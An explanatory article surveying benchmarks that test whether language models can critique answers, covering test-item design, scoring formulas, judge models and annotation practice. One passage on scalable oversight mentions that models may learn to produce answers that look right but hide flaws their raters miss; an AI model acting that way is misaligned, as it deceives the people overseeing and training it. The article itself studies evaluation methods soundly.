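# Benchmarks for testing whether language models can critique responses: formats, dimensions, response qualities and annotation practice

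## What a critique benchmark contains

A critique benchmark tests how well a language model can find what is wrong with an answer. An ordinary benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a rule for marking the model's answers, which lets researchers compare models. A critique benchmark also supplies the answers, usually written by another model, and the model under test has to mark them right or wrong, score them, describe their faults or write something better. The first broad benchmarks of this kind date from 2023, but their method is older and comes from research on machine translation.

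### The parts of a test item

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test item that begins with the question "How do I make escargot?", taken from AlpacaEval, a public collection of instructions for testing chatbots. The answer, generated by the small open model InternLM-7B, is to put the snails in a container under a damp cloth, or in a plastic bag, and leave them in the refrigerator overnight. It ends without explaining how to cook them.

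The critic is the model under test, and the response is the answer it must critique, like this one. Besides the question and the response, the item has three other parts.

| Part | What it is | In the escargot item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The instruction or problem that the response addresses | "How do I make escargot?" |
| Response | The answer under critique | Store the snails overnight |
| Response-quality label | The benchmark's record of how good the response is | "Low", with a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 |
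| Requested critique | What the critic has to produce | A score, a written critique, a corrected recipe |
| Grading rule | The way from the critic's output to the critic's result | Agreement with human scores; a mark out of 10 for each text |

The score is a scalar critique, meaning a single number or label. The written part is a textual critique, which describes the flaws in ordinary language and may suggest repairs. Lan and colleagues store a good example of each kind with the item. Their textual critique explains that escargot is a dish of cooked land snails, usually a French appetiser, and that the response should have covered cleaning the snails, the ingredients and the cooking. In their corrected recipe, the cook soaks the snails in salted water for a couple of hours, fills a snail dish with snails and garlic butter, and bakes it for about 15 minutes at 175°C. A stored text like this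 is called a reference critique, and the critic does not see it while writing its own feedback. When the task is to correct the recipe, the critic receives the question, the response and a piece of feedback.

Each of the three outputs needs its own grading rule. For the scores, Lan and colleagues compute a correlation, which is high when the critic ranks many responses in much the same order as people did. A critic's score of 3 for the snail advice therefore can't be marked right or wrong by itself, because the correlation depends on whether the critic gives better responses higher scores.

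Such arithmetic doesn't work for the textual critique, because two good critiques of the same response may share almost no phrases. Lan and colleagues instead have GPT-4, an OpenAI model, score it. GPT-4 receives the question, the response, the reference critique and the critic's text, writes a comparison, and then scores the critic's text from 1 to 10. The reference critique counts as an 8, so a critic can score higher than the reference. Lan and colleagues score the corrected recipe in a similar way. For mathematics and programming questions, they can instead compare a corrected answer with the known solution or run the corrected code.

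The two scales are easy to confuse. The 2 out of 7 rates the advice about snails, while the mark out of 10 rates the critique of that advice. A critique that gave the response a 2 and explained that it never covers cooking should earn a high mark. One that praised the storage tips as clear and only suggested adding how long snails keep should earn a low mark, however well written it was.

GPT-4 acts here as the judge model, the model that a benchmark's builders use to grade textual critiques. One model can be both critic and judge. GPT-4-turbo grades the critics in CriticEval and is also one of the critics tested. The distinction between the two roles matters when a result looks odd, because a low mark may mean that the critic overlooked the missing cooking instructions or that the judge model missed that the critic had found them. Benchmarks that collect only scores or labels need no judge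 model, since a short program can compare those with the stored ones.

### From checking metrics to testing critics

Lan and colleagues also had people grade some of the critiques, to check whether the judge model's marks agreed with human ones. Researchers call this meta-evaluation, which means testing an evaluator, usually by comparing its judgements with people's. The practice took shape in machine translation. Having people assess translations was slow and expensive, so developers relied on automatic metrics, programs that score a translation by comparing it with a human translator's version. The best known, BLEU, counts the short sequences of words that the two translations share.

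A metric is useful only if its scores follow human opinion, and by the mid-2000s there were doubts that BLEU's did. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) measured how closely eleven metrics agreed with human judgements of translations. More than 100 people spent 330 hours making those judgements. They scored translations for fluency and for how much of the meaning survived, and they ranked competing versions.

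WMT, a yearly meeting on machine translation, has included a contest between metrics since 2008. For the 2022 edition, which later papers cite as WMT-22, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, relied mainly on professional translators, who marked each error in a translation and graded its severity. To test metrics for summaries in a similar way, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected the summaries that 16 systems had produced for 100 news articles. Experts and crowd workers rated the summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and the researchers correlated 14 automatic metrics with these ratings.

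The escargot item has the same structure. The text for translation corresponds to the question, the translation to the response, the human rating to the response-quality label, and the metric to the critic. Lan and colleagues can therefore list SummEval and WMT-22 in the same table as the newer critique benchmarks. BLEU produces only a number, but a language model can also give reasons and propose a correction, and a benchmark can test both.

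The 2025 translation evaluation contest, described in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025), also had separate tasks for scoring translations, detecting errors in them and correcting them with as few edits as possible. WMT (2026) has continued the series with an updated structure.

### Critique ability as a subject of its own

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a June 2022 paper from OpenAI, treats writing critiques as a task that can be defined, trained and measured separately. It works mostly with summaries that answer a particular question about a text. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be "Minecraft Steve", a video game character. The question is about the story's setting, and the answer places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is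 that the answer should mention the video game, and a revised answer does so.

Saunders and colleagues also defined several related tasks: deciding whether an answer contains any flaw, judging whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and improving an answer with or without a critique. Later benchmarks test most of these tasks, and the main one they add is comparing two answers.

Their aim was to train models that help people. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (October 2023), Luo, Lin and colleagues introduced a general test for any model. They objected that earlier work had used critiques to improve performance on particular tasks without making clear what "critique" meant. They defined critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries" and built a benchmark of about 3,000 items from school mathematics, programming and question answering.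 They described it as the first to assess the ability comprehensively across diverse tasks.

In one of their items, the task is to find the cost per razor when Heather buys two packs of four. A pack costs $4, the second is free, and she has a $2 coupon. The response counts both packs at full price, subtracts the coupon and arrives at 75 cents. A critic has to notice that the response ignores the free pack. Heather pays $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, so the response is incorrect. Luo and colleagues prompt the critic to write an analysis before its conclusion, but they compare only the conclusion with the stored label. A conclusion that classes a response as correct or incorrect is called a verdict, and it is the simplest form of scalar critique.

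Luo and colleagues define critique ability as identifying flaws, while Lan and colleagues also include correcting them. On the escargot item, for example, a model may recognize that storing snails is not a way to cook them but not know how to bake them in garlic butter. That model would fully meet Luo and colleagues' definition but could still lose marks in CriticEval for its recipe.

Two different benchmarks are called CriticBench. Luo and colleagues (2023), from Google Research and the University of California San Diego, introduced the first. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced the second four months later. The second has about 3,800 items from 15 datasets, and the critic must correct the response as well as judge it. A score "on CriticBench" is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark was used. The comparison in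 CriticEval lists the later benchmark as released and the earlier one as unreleased, so results from outside groups probably refer to the later one.

### Why researchers want to measure it

The most obvious reason is that people who grade model outputs are slow and expensive, and a model that grades the way they do could take over much of the work.

A good critic might also help models improve, and Lan and colleagues distinguish two stages where this can happen. While answering, a model can use a textual critique to revise its draft. During training, scalar critiques can separate a model's better responses from its worse ones, and developers then train the model towards the better ones. In their slides on CriticEval, Lan, Zhang and colleagues also say that reward models, which supply scores during training, may judge more robustly if they first write a critique.

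Saunders and colleagues wanted to improve human oversight of models. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, which works only as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Where they cannot, as with long programs or obscure facts, a model may learn to produce answers that look right but contain flaws its raters tend to miss. The problem of giving models useful feedback on such tasks is called scalable oversight. Critiques are one proposed remedy, on the assumption that confirming a fault somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. For example, somebody who has never eaten snails might accept the refrigerator advice, but if a critic points out that it contains no cooking step, that person can check this in seconds.

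These purposes put different demands on a benchmark. A developer who wants to discard poor training examples needs only the 2, but a person deciding whether to trust an answer also needs the reason, and it has to be the true one. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the earlier research on oversight for testing only whether an overseer reached the right yes-or-no decision. They argue that an overseer can reject a flawed solution for a mistaken reason, and that without knowing what error the overseer found, we can be less confident that the method will work on other problems. They therefore assembled five datasets, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts either confirmed the solutions or identified their errors.

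The aims can also conflict. Luo and colleagues are interested in self-critique, where a model assesses its own responses, because it could let models improve with little human involvement, but they acknowledge that less human involvement is also a risk. They also doubt that self-critique will be easy, since a model aware of a flaw would logically not have produced it. This doubt does not apply in the same way when a model critiques another model's work.

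### Four design choices

Anybody who builds a critique benchmark has to settle four matters, and existing benchmarks differ on all of them.

- The critique can be a number or a text. For the razor problem Luo and colleagues grade only the verdict "incorrect", although the critic has also written an analysis.
- The benchmark can cover one or more critique dimensions, that is, kinds of critique task: feedback on a single response, comparison of two responses, correction, and meta-feedback, which is the critique of a piece of feedback. Lin and colleagues cover two of them, feedback and correction.
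- The response-quality label can hold anything from no information to the exact place of the error. The snail advice carries the grade "low", which tells a researcher how bad the response is but not where it goes wrong.
- People can do much or little of the work behind the labels and reference critiques. In CriticEval, GPT-4 drafted the textual critiques, and human annotators then reviewed and revised them.

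## Critiques as numbers: verdicts, scores and preferences

In a scalar critique, the critic calls a response correct or incorrect, gives it a score, or says which of two responses is better. A formula then turns the comparison with the stored labels into a result. Depending on the formula, a critic that ignores the responses can earn anything from 0 to 68 points out of 100.

### Verdicts

Luo and colleagues use the simplest formula, accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the label. Their benchmark has 3,234 items, and exactly half of the responses are correct, so a critic that guesses at random or always gives the same verdict scores about 50%.

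The questions came from three public datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (Python programming) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). Google's PaLM 2 models, in several sizes, answered each question 64 times, or 100 times for programming, which produced about 780,000 responses. A program labelled each response by comparing the final number with the known answer, running the code against tests, or checking which multiple-choice option the model had picked.

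They sampled correct and incorrect responses to each question from this pool, favouring convincing wrong answers, and then filtered the questions by difficulty. They measured difficulty by the correctness rate, which is the number of times a model gave the right answer divided by the number of times it gave its most common wrong answer. If 24 of 64 attempts are right and 30 agree on the same wrong answer, the rate is 0.8. A rate near 1 means that the model gives the two answers about equally often. For mathematics they kept questions with rates between about 0.35 and 1.41, which includes the razor problem at 0.93. The programming dataset was too small for such a strict filter, so they removed only the easier questions, which probably makes that part of the benchmark harder than the rest.

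In Luo and colleagues' 2023 results, medium-sized and smaller models did about as well as guessing. PaLM-2-L, the largest of the PaLM 2 models, clearly beat guessing on mathematics and TruthfulQA but reached only 54.14% on programming. Luo and colleagues note that even expert engineers often struggle to judge code without running it. When the PaLM 2 models judged their own answers, the larger ones did better on mathematics, but no size beat guessing on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch an arithmetic slip when it checks its answer, but if a misconception caused the error, the model still has that misconception when it checks.

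If a critic's output contains no verdict, the program records "correct". A model that never produced a verdict in the required form would therefore score 50%, the same as a model that guessed, though Luo and colleagues say missing verdicts were rare.

For their 3,825 items, Lin and colleagues had eight models from the GPT, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna families answer questions on mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, programming and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. A program compared the answers with the known ones, GPT-4 checked them again, and people settled the disagreements. One item asks how long two machines will take to make ten yo-yos if one makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other every 9. The correct option is C, 36 minutes, but the response calculates 120 minutes and answers "C) 120". The program matched the letter C and marked the answer correct, while GPT-4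 and the human reviewer both marked it wrong. In the finished benchmark, 51.63% of the responses are wrong.

Lin and colleagues score the verdicts with F1, which measures how well a critic finds the wrong responses. F1 combines precision, the share of responses flagged as wrong that really are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong responses that the critic flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

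They chose F1 partly to guard against an uneven mix of right and wrong responses. Their baseline is the score for random guessing, 50.80. A critic that flags half the responses at random has a precision of 51.63%, the share of wrong responses in the whole set, and a recall of 50%, which together give an F1 of 50.80.

A critic that flags every response as wrong does much better than random guessing. Its precision is 51.63%, the share of responses that are wrong, and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5163 × 1 / 1.5163, or about 68. Lin and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated here from their formula and their share of wrong responses. GPT-3.5, given a few worked examples in the prompt, scored 59.88, which is nine points above random guessing but eight points below flagging everything. Of the 15 models tested with worked examples in early 2024, only GPT-4, at 86.04,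 scored above 68.

This doesn't make GPT-3.5 a worse critic than one that rejects everything, because F1 doesn't count the correct responses that a critic rightly accepts. A critic that rejects everything accepts none of them, so its accuracy would be only 51.63%.

The same calculation shows why F1 scores from different subjects are hard to compare. About 66% of the mathematics responses are wrong, against about 35% of the symbolic reasoning ones, so flagging every response as wrong would score about 80 on mathematics and 51 on symbolic reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored similarly on the two subjects, but its 62.01 on mathematics is well below that baseline, while its 64.49 on symbolic reasoning is well above it.

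Results can also change with the wording of the prompt. When Lin and colleagues asked Vicuna-13b, a small open model, for a verdict alone, it flagged 22.04% of the responses. When they asked for an analysis as well, it flagged only 4.8%, and its F1 fell from 40.99 to 11.84. They suggest that the model had too little training on critique tasks. The second prompt also required a structured data format, so the request for an analysis may not be the only cause.

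The published figures imply that Vicuna-13b's precision was about 69% with both prompts, so the responses it flagged were wrong about equally often, and more often than if it had flagged at random. The change of prompt affected how readily it flagged responses. A single F1 score can't separate a model's ability to recognize errors from its tendency to report them, but publishing precision and recall alongside it would.

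Accuracy and F1 also leave out the critic's reasons. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques written for Lin and colleagues' benchmark, and 26% of the critiques were poor even though the verdict was right.

### Scores

A verdict treats a nearly perfect response and a hopeless one alike if both contain an error. Scores allow for degrees. For the ratings in CriticEval, Lan and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which compares the critic's ranking with the human one. If no two responses have the same score, the formula is

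ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's rank in the human list and its rank in the critic's list. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. Lan and colleagues multiply the result by 100.

Because only ranks count, the formula overlooks some large errors. Suppose two critics rate the same five responses:

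| Response | Human score | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Fifth | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean squared error | | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Critic A adds two points to every human score and still gets a perfect correlation. Critic B gets three scores exactly right and swaps the last two, which lowers its correlation to 0.9. If a developer keeps every response rated 4 or higher as training material, two responses qualify by the human scores. Critic B would keep the same two, but Critic A would keep four.

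Real critics do inflate scores, though less evenly than Critic A. Lan and colleagues found that people often scored the worst responses near 1, while models tended to score them higher. Their 2024 correlations, which don't measure how generous a critic is, were 63.54 for GPT-4-turbo, 51.44 for GPT-3.5-turbo and −8.09 for Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open model whose result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

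Rank correlation suits the older tests of automatic metrics, such as SummEval, which has 1,600 scored summaries by Lan and colleagues' count, and the Chinese-to-English part of WMT-22, which has 33,750 scored items. Their users mostly want to know which system is better, and a metric that scores every system too high by the same amount still ranks them in the right order.

Correlations from different benchmarks may not be comparable. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) reports SummEval results as Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by checking whether they put each pair of items in the same order. Critic B orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so its tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8, while its Spearman correlation is 0.9. The Shannon Game paper also ranks whole summarization systems by their average scores, whereas *HaRiM+* (2022) describes tau on the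 same benchmark as a measure of how well a metric ranks individual article-summary pairs. Averaging hides many errors, so a metric can rank 16 systems well and still misjudge many individual summaries. CriticEval's correlations are for individual responses.

In *RealMath-Eval* (June 2026), Mao, Xu and colleagues measure the size of the errors instead. The benchmark contains 224 handwritten answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems in topics such as trigonometry and sequences. The critic, which they call a judge, receives the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the student's answer, then writes an analysis and gives a score. They square the difference between this score and an expert's, and average the squares over all the answers. On this measure, Critic A's error is 4, ten times Critic B's.

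| Grader | Mean squared error | Exact agreement | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 0.18 | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

Two people who applied the marking scheme never differed by two points or more, which shows that it leaves little room for honest disagreement. The best of the four models differed from the expert by at least two points on about a quarter of the answers. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

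The analyses show that some of these critics had found the error. In one trigonometry problem, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro identified this as a major error but awarded 11 points out of 14, giving partial credit for the later steps because it judged that they followed sensibly from the mistake. The expert gave 2, because the marking scheme gives no credit for later work once the function is wrong. In a problem about a sequence, Gemini noted an incomplete proof and an error in a sum but gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

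Mao and colleagues conclude that in these two cases the critic had more trouble deciding how heavily to penalize errors than detecting them. Two chosen examples can't show how common this is, but the team also sorted Gemini's 64 large disagreements by cause, and the biggest group, 26 cases, concerned how severely to penalize a mistake. A critic of this kind could help a student who wants to know what went wrong, yet be unsuitable for marking the exam. A benchmark that records only the score would not measure how well the critic identifies errors.

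Extra instructions did not help much. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify the work before scoring it, the share of answers it misgraded by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. The source of the responses made a larger difference. On 224 solutions to the same problems written by language models, Gemini's squared error was 1.24, less than half its error on the students' work, though DeepSeek's error was barely lower. The two CriticBenches and CriticEval use responses written by models, so their results may overstate how well the same critics would grade people's work.

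Squared error has drawbacks too. One large miss can raise the average substantially. The nine-point gap on the trigonometry problem adds 81 to the sum, which accounts for about an eighth of Gemini's average. The measure also doesn't distinguish critics that consistently score too high from critics that score erratically. Subtracting two points from every score would eliminate Critic A's error, but no constant adjustment would correct Critic B's. Reporting a correlation alongside the squared error would show this difference, and both can be computed from the same stored scores.

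### Preferences

Asking a critic which of two responses is better avoids the problem of generous scoring, since the critic doesn't use a scale. Lan and colleagues list MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark for chat assistants, as a scalar benchmark that measures critics' accuracy.

Preferences have their own weakness, called position bias. Many models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, such as coming first. If a benchmark shows each pair only once and the better response comes first in most pairs, a critic that favours the first response will look skilled.

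Lan and colleagues therefore show each pair twice, in both orders, and give credit only if the critic picks the better response both times. In one item, a user asks whether the makers of the new Elder Scrolls game have announced a release date. Response A gives a date in 2015, but for a different game in the series. Response B says it can't look this up and suggests the official website. The benchmark labels B as the better response. A critic that always chooses the first response picks A in one order and B in the other, so it gets no credit.

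The comparison score is the share of pairs on which the critic is right in both orders. A critic that flips a coin each time scores ½ × ½, or 25%, rather than the usual 50%, and one that always picks the first response scores 0. In the comparison prompt that Lan and colleagues show, the critic may also answer that neither response is significantly better. That answer never earns credit, so a critic that picks at random among the three options scores ⅓ × ⅓, or about 11%.

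Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5.33, far below a coin flip. This doesn't necessarily mean that it usually prefers the worse response, since it may have favoured one position or often called the pair a tie. A critic can be right in one of the two orders and still earn no credit for the pair, so Qwen-7B-Chat's ordinary accuracy, which counts each order separately, could have been anywhere from about 5% to 53%. A benchmark that used ordinary accuracy might have reported a score close to guessing.

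GPT-4-turbo scored 57.33, well above chance but less impressive than it would be if chance were 0. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't tell which response was better, it could tell in about 43% of the pairs, and the rest of its score came from guesses that were right both times. If it always chose the first response when unsure, it could tell in about 57%. The true figure depends on how it behaves when unsure, which can't be determined from the score alone.

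Across all the models that Lan and colleagues tested, the mean comparison score was 27.00 on translation, chat, question answering, summaries and harmlessness, and 11.36 on mathematics and programming. They take this to mean that the mathematics and programming tasks are harder. A score of 11.36 is also almost exactly what choosing at random among three options would give, so the average critic of 2024 showed no usable ability to compare responses on those tasks.

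Position bias may explain part of the gap in preference scores between GPT-3.5-turbo (40.67) and the reward model UltraRM-13B (54.67). Their correlations with human scores were nearly the same, at 51.44 and 52.33. A reward model scores each response separately, so changing the order can't change its preference. However, the two models also differ in many other ways.

Different chance levels cause problems when a benchmark combines its results. To compute CriticEval's overall score on the scalar tasks, Lan and colleagues first rescale the correlations from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 100, so a correlation of zero becomes 50 points. They then average four numbers, which are two rescaled correlations, the comparison score and the share of successful corrections. A critic whose scores are unrelated to human scores therefore gets 25 points from the correlations alone. Qwen-7B-Chat scored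 34.87 overall, and about 25 of those points came from its two correlations, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### The case for scalar formats

Despite these weaknesses, scalar critiques can be graded cheaply without a judge model, and anyone with the stored labels and a critic's outputs can recompute the result exactly. This is harder when the grade depends on a commercial model that its developer may change or withdraw. The critic's own output can still vary between runs. Luo and colleagues averaged the results of eight runs per model, while Lin and colleagues turned off random sampling.

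Lin and colleagues defend using verdicts on similar grounds. Detailed scores need criteria that differ from task to task, and checking them requires either costly human annotation or a model such as GPT-4, which makes errors and has biases. A benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the standard also can't properly test GPT-4. They argue that for reasoning problems, the critic's ability to detect an error matters most. That is reasonable for a school mathematics problem with one right answer, but less so for the snail recipe, where a cook would learn little about what to do from the verdict "incorrect".

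Verdicts can also be useful without explanations. Luo and colleagues had models answer each GSM8K problem 64 times and normally took the most common answer. When the answers disagreed, they first had the model judge its own answers and discarded those it called incorrect. This filtering used only the verdicts and raised accuracy slightly, from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM 2, from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4.

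Low cost allows for large benchmarks, but published sizes can be misleading. Tang and colleagues' table of critique benchmarks lists 0 test items for Luo and colleagues' benchmark. Lan and colleagues count 3,234 scalar items and 0 textual ones for the same benchmark, so the zero is right only for textual critiques. Tang and colleagues' table also lists 3,825 items for Lin and colleagues' benchmark, all of them scalar, and 3,608 for CriticEval, which covers only its textual items. The column therefore mixes scalar and textual counts.

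## Critiques as text, graded by a judge model

Textual critiques are hard to grade because good ones can differ in wording, length and the faults they point out.

*Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks for great investments "with no risk at all". The response recommends the stock market, mutual funds, bonds and real estate. ChatGPT's critique is that no investment is free of risk. Wang and colleagues trained a small model at Meta, also called Shepherd, to write critiques. Its critique objects that the response lists risky investments and suggests certificates of deposit, government bonds or money market funds. The critique from Alpaca, another small model, praises the response as well structured and comprehensive.

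ChatGPT and Shepherd both catch the error, but ChatGPT rejects the idea of a risk-free investment, while Shepherd lists some possible ones. If a benchmark used ChatGPT's critique as the reference and counted shared words, as BLEU does for translations, Shepherd would lose marks for its list. Grading these critiques properly requires knowing that shares can lose value and deciding how much a useful suggestion is worth. Most benchmarks for textual critiques use a judge model for this.

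### Grading without a reference

Wang and colleagues assembled 352 test items. They took 50 from each of six public datasets and added 52 questions posted on Reddit between June 2022 and June 2023, after ChatGPT's training data ended.

GPT-4 graded the critiques in two ways. In the first, it scored each critique from 1 to 7. A critique scored at most 3 if its verdict was wrong or vague, and at least 4 if its verdict was correct. A critique of a wrong answer had to highlight the most important errors and give very actionable suggestions to earn a 7. In the second, GPT-4 read two critiques of the same answer and chose the better one, or neither. People also graded critiques in both ways.

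| Critic | Mean score from GPT-4 | Mean score from people | Shepherd's win rate against it, by GPT-4 | Shepherd's win rate against it, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.69 | 2.91 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| SelFee | 5.49 | 3.84 | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.59 | 56.0% | 49.6% |
| Shepherd | 5.37 | 4.41 | | |

GPT-4 scored Shepherd slightly below SelFee, another small critique model, and far below ChatGPT, but preferred Shepherd to both in pairwise comparisons. It also scored more generously than people did, giving Alpaca 4.69 where people gave it 2.91, a score that puts Alpaca's typical critique among those with a wrong or vague verdict. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 rewarded SelFee for asking for more examples even when the response already had plenty. They recommend comparing critiques in pairs rather than scoring them.

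Part of the gap may come from the procedure, since people saw all the critiques of an answer together, while GPT-4 scored each one alone. In the human ratings, ChatGPT's published average of 4.59 is higher than its score on any of the seven datasets. The plain mean of those scores is 4.31, compared with 4.55 for Shepherd. People rated Shepherd above SelFee whichever average is used.

Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4's pairwise choices align well with people's, which holds for the overall results against Alpaca and SelFee but less well for those against ChatGPT. On PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical reasoning, Shepherd beat ChatGPT 66% of the time when GPT-4 judged and 43% when people did. Win rates also don't show how often GPT-4 and people chose the same critique, because two graders can reach the same total while disagreeing about many pairs.

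A judge model without a reference has to rely on its own knowledge. In one case, only Shepherd found the error in an answer. GPT-4, as the judge, apparently failed to recognize the error, so it gave Shepherd a low score and gave high scores to the critics that had approved the answer.

*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also compared pairs of critiques. It tested Auto-J, a model trained to evaluate responses, on 232 items. GPT-4 compared each of Auto-J's critiques with one that ChatGPT had written for the same item. According to the project's repository, Auto-J won 73.7% of these comparisons, tied 2.2% and lost 24.1%. People judged critiques too, but the repository's figure for agreement between GPT-4 and people, 62.28%, is for choosing between two responses, not two critiques. A win rate also depends on the critiques used as the baseline, and once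 most critics easily beat ChatGPT's 2023 critiques, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) returned to single scores. GPT-4 rated critiques from 1 to 7 on 450 instructions, 50 from each of nine datasets, using a prompt adapted from Wang and colleagues. The paper's own critic, UltraCM-13B, scored 5.92, close to GPT-3.5-turbo's 6.17. The paper describes no human check of these ratings. It reports that GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time, but those figures again concern responses, not critiques.

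UltraCM was trained on critiques written by GPT-4, so its style may have suited the judge. When Lan and colleagues graded the same two models against reference critiques, UltraCM scored 4.12 out of 10 and GPT-3.5-turbo 5.21, a wider gap even allowing for the longer scale. The test items were different, so this is only weak evidence that UltraCM's earlier ratings were too high.

*The Critique of Critique* (2024) measures this more directly. When GPT-4 scored two sets of critiques without help, its scores correlated with the gold scores at 0.51 and 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. One remedy is to have people check the judge, as in *CritiqueLLM* (2023), where GPT-4 picks the better of two critiques and people then verify its choices. This brings back some of the expense the judge model was meant to save.

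### Grading against a reference

CriticEval's reference critiques, which count as 8 out of 10, can change a mark sharply. Lan and colleagues show this with a request for a Koldskål recipe, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish. The response lists chopped onion, carrot, celery and cabbage, then repeats itself. One critique of it reads in full, "The recipe for Koldskål is not provided."

Without a reference, GPT-4 gave this one-sentence critique an 8 and called it succinct. The reference critique covers the wrong ingredients, the repetition and the missing instructions, and explains what the dish should contain. When GPT-4 was given the reference for comparison, it lowered the score to 2.

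Lan and colleagues consider the score of 2 more reasonable. But the critique is true and would be enough to stop a cook from using the recipe. In another of their examples, a response names "In the Mood", recorded in 1939, as music from the 1920s. Qwen-72B-Chat's critique missed this error, asked only for more context, and also scored 2. A detailed reference makes the judge stricter about omissions, and in these two cases a true but incomplete critique scored no better than one that missed a false statement.

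To test the method, Lan and colleagues had three people score critiques from four models and compared these scores with those from judge models. In a second experiment, people scored 450 critiques from five models to check the grading of corrections and comparisons. The table gives the correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100. Lan and colleagues tried removing the reference only for feedback.

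| Text under judgement | GPT-4 with reference | GPT-4 without reference | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 66.18 | 47.26 | 79.03 |
| Correction | 82.10 | | 87.04 |
| Comparison | 70.27 | | 76.55 |

For feedback, the reference closes about 60% of the gap between GPT-4 without it and the human level. It also helps some weaker judges, raising Qwen-1.5-72B from 22.35 to 38.97. GPT-3.5-turbo only goes from 16.38 to 17.28, since a reference is of little use to a judge that can't work out how two critiques differ.

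The people who scored corrections and comparisons followed the same protocol as GPT-4. They probably also read the references, which could explain some of the agreement. If a reference omits an error, it can mislead both a person and a judge model, and their scores would still correlate. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, similarly acknowledges that some correlation is to be expected because its human graders and its judge model both work from a reference solution.

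Agreement between judge models and humans also depends on the subject. Averaged over all the models that Lan and colleagues tested as judges, the correlation with human scores for feedback was 23.06 on mathematics and programming but only 3.12 on translation, chat, question answering, summaries and harmlessness. Most of these models are much weaker judges than GPT-4, but the gap suggests that critiques are harder to judge when the question has no single right answer, which is also when a benchmark most needs a judge model.

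Newer research on other kinds of text supports the use of references. *RAVEL* (2026) tests how models write and edit. On the task of writing a whole text, a judge model with a reference and a scoring rubric agreed with people about which of two texts was better 92% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference, which is not much better than chance.

Judge models have also improved since GPT-4, though unevenly. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 of them on scoring answers, and 27 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.01 between a judge model's and people's ratings of how surprising a story was. Benchmark builders therefore need to test their judge on critiques, since good results on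 another kind of text may not carry over.

### What goes wrong in critiques

A developer can't tell from a score out of 10 what to improve. Lan and colleagues had annotators sort the faults in the critiques into eleven types, plus a category for the rest.

| Task | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Feedback and comparison | Misses errors; lacks good suggestions; calls correct content wrong; contains errors; is correct but complex; is wordy, repetitive or irrelevant |
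| Comparison only | Lacks an effective analysis of the two responses; prefers the wrong response |
| Correction | Doesn't follow the feedback well; improves the response but falls short of the reference; contains errors |

When giving feedback, critics most often failed by overlooking errors or not offering good suggestions. When comparing two responses, they most often failed to analyse the difference between them. When correcting a response, their most common failure was improving it without matching the reference. Critiques with omissions or false statements usually received the lowest marks.

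Lan and colleagues also had people write critiques for the test set, and GPT-4 graded them in the same way. People's feedback averaged 5.61, compared with 7.84 for GPT-4-turbo's. Missed errors made up 21% of the faults in people's feedback and 18% of those in GPT-4's. Calling correct content wrong made up 11% of people's faults and 16% of GPT-4's. These are shares of each writer's own faults, so they don't show who made more of either kind.

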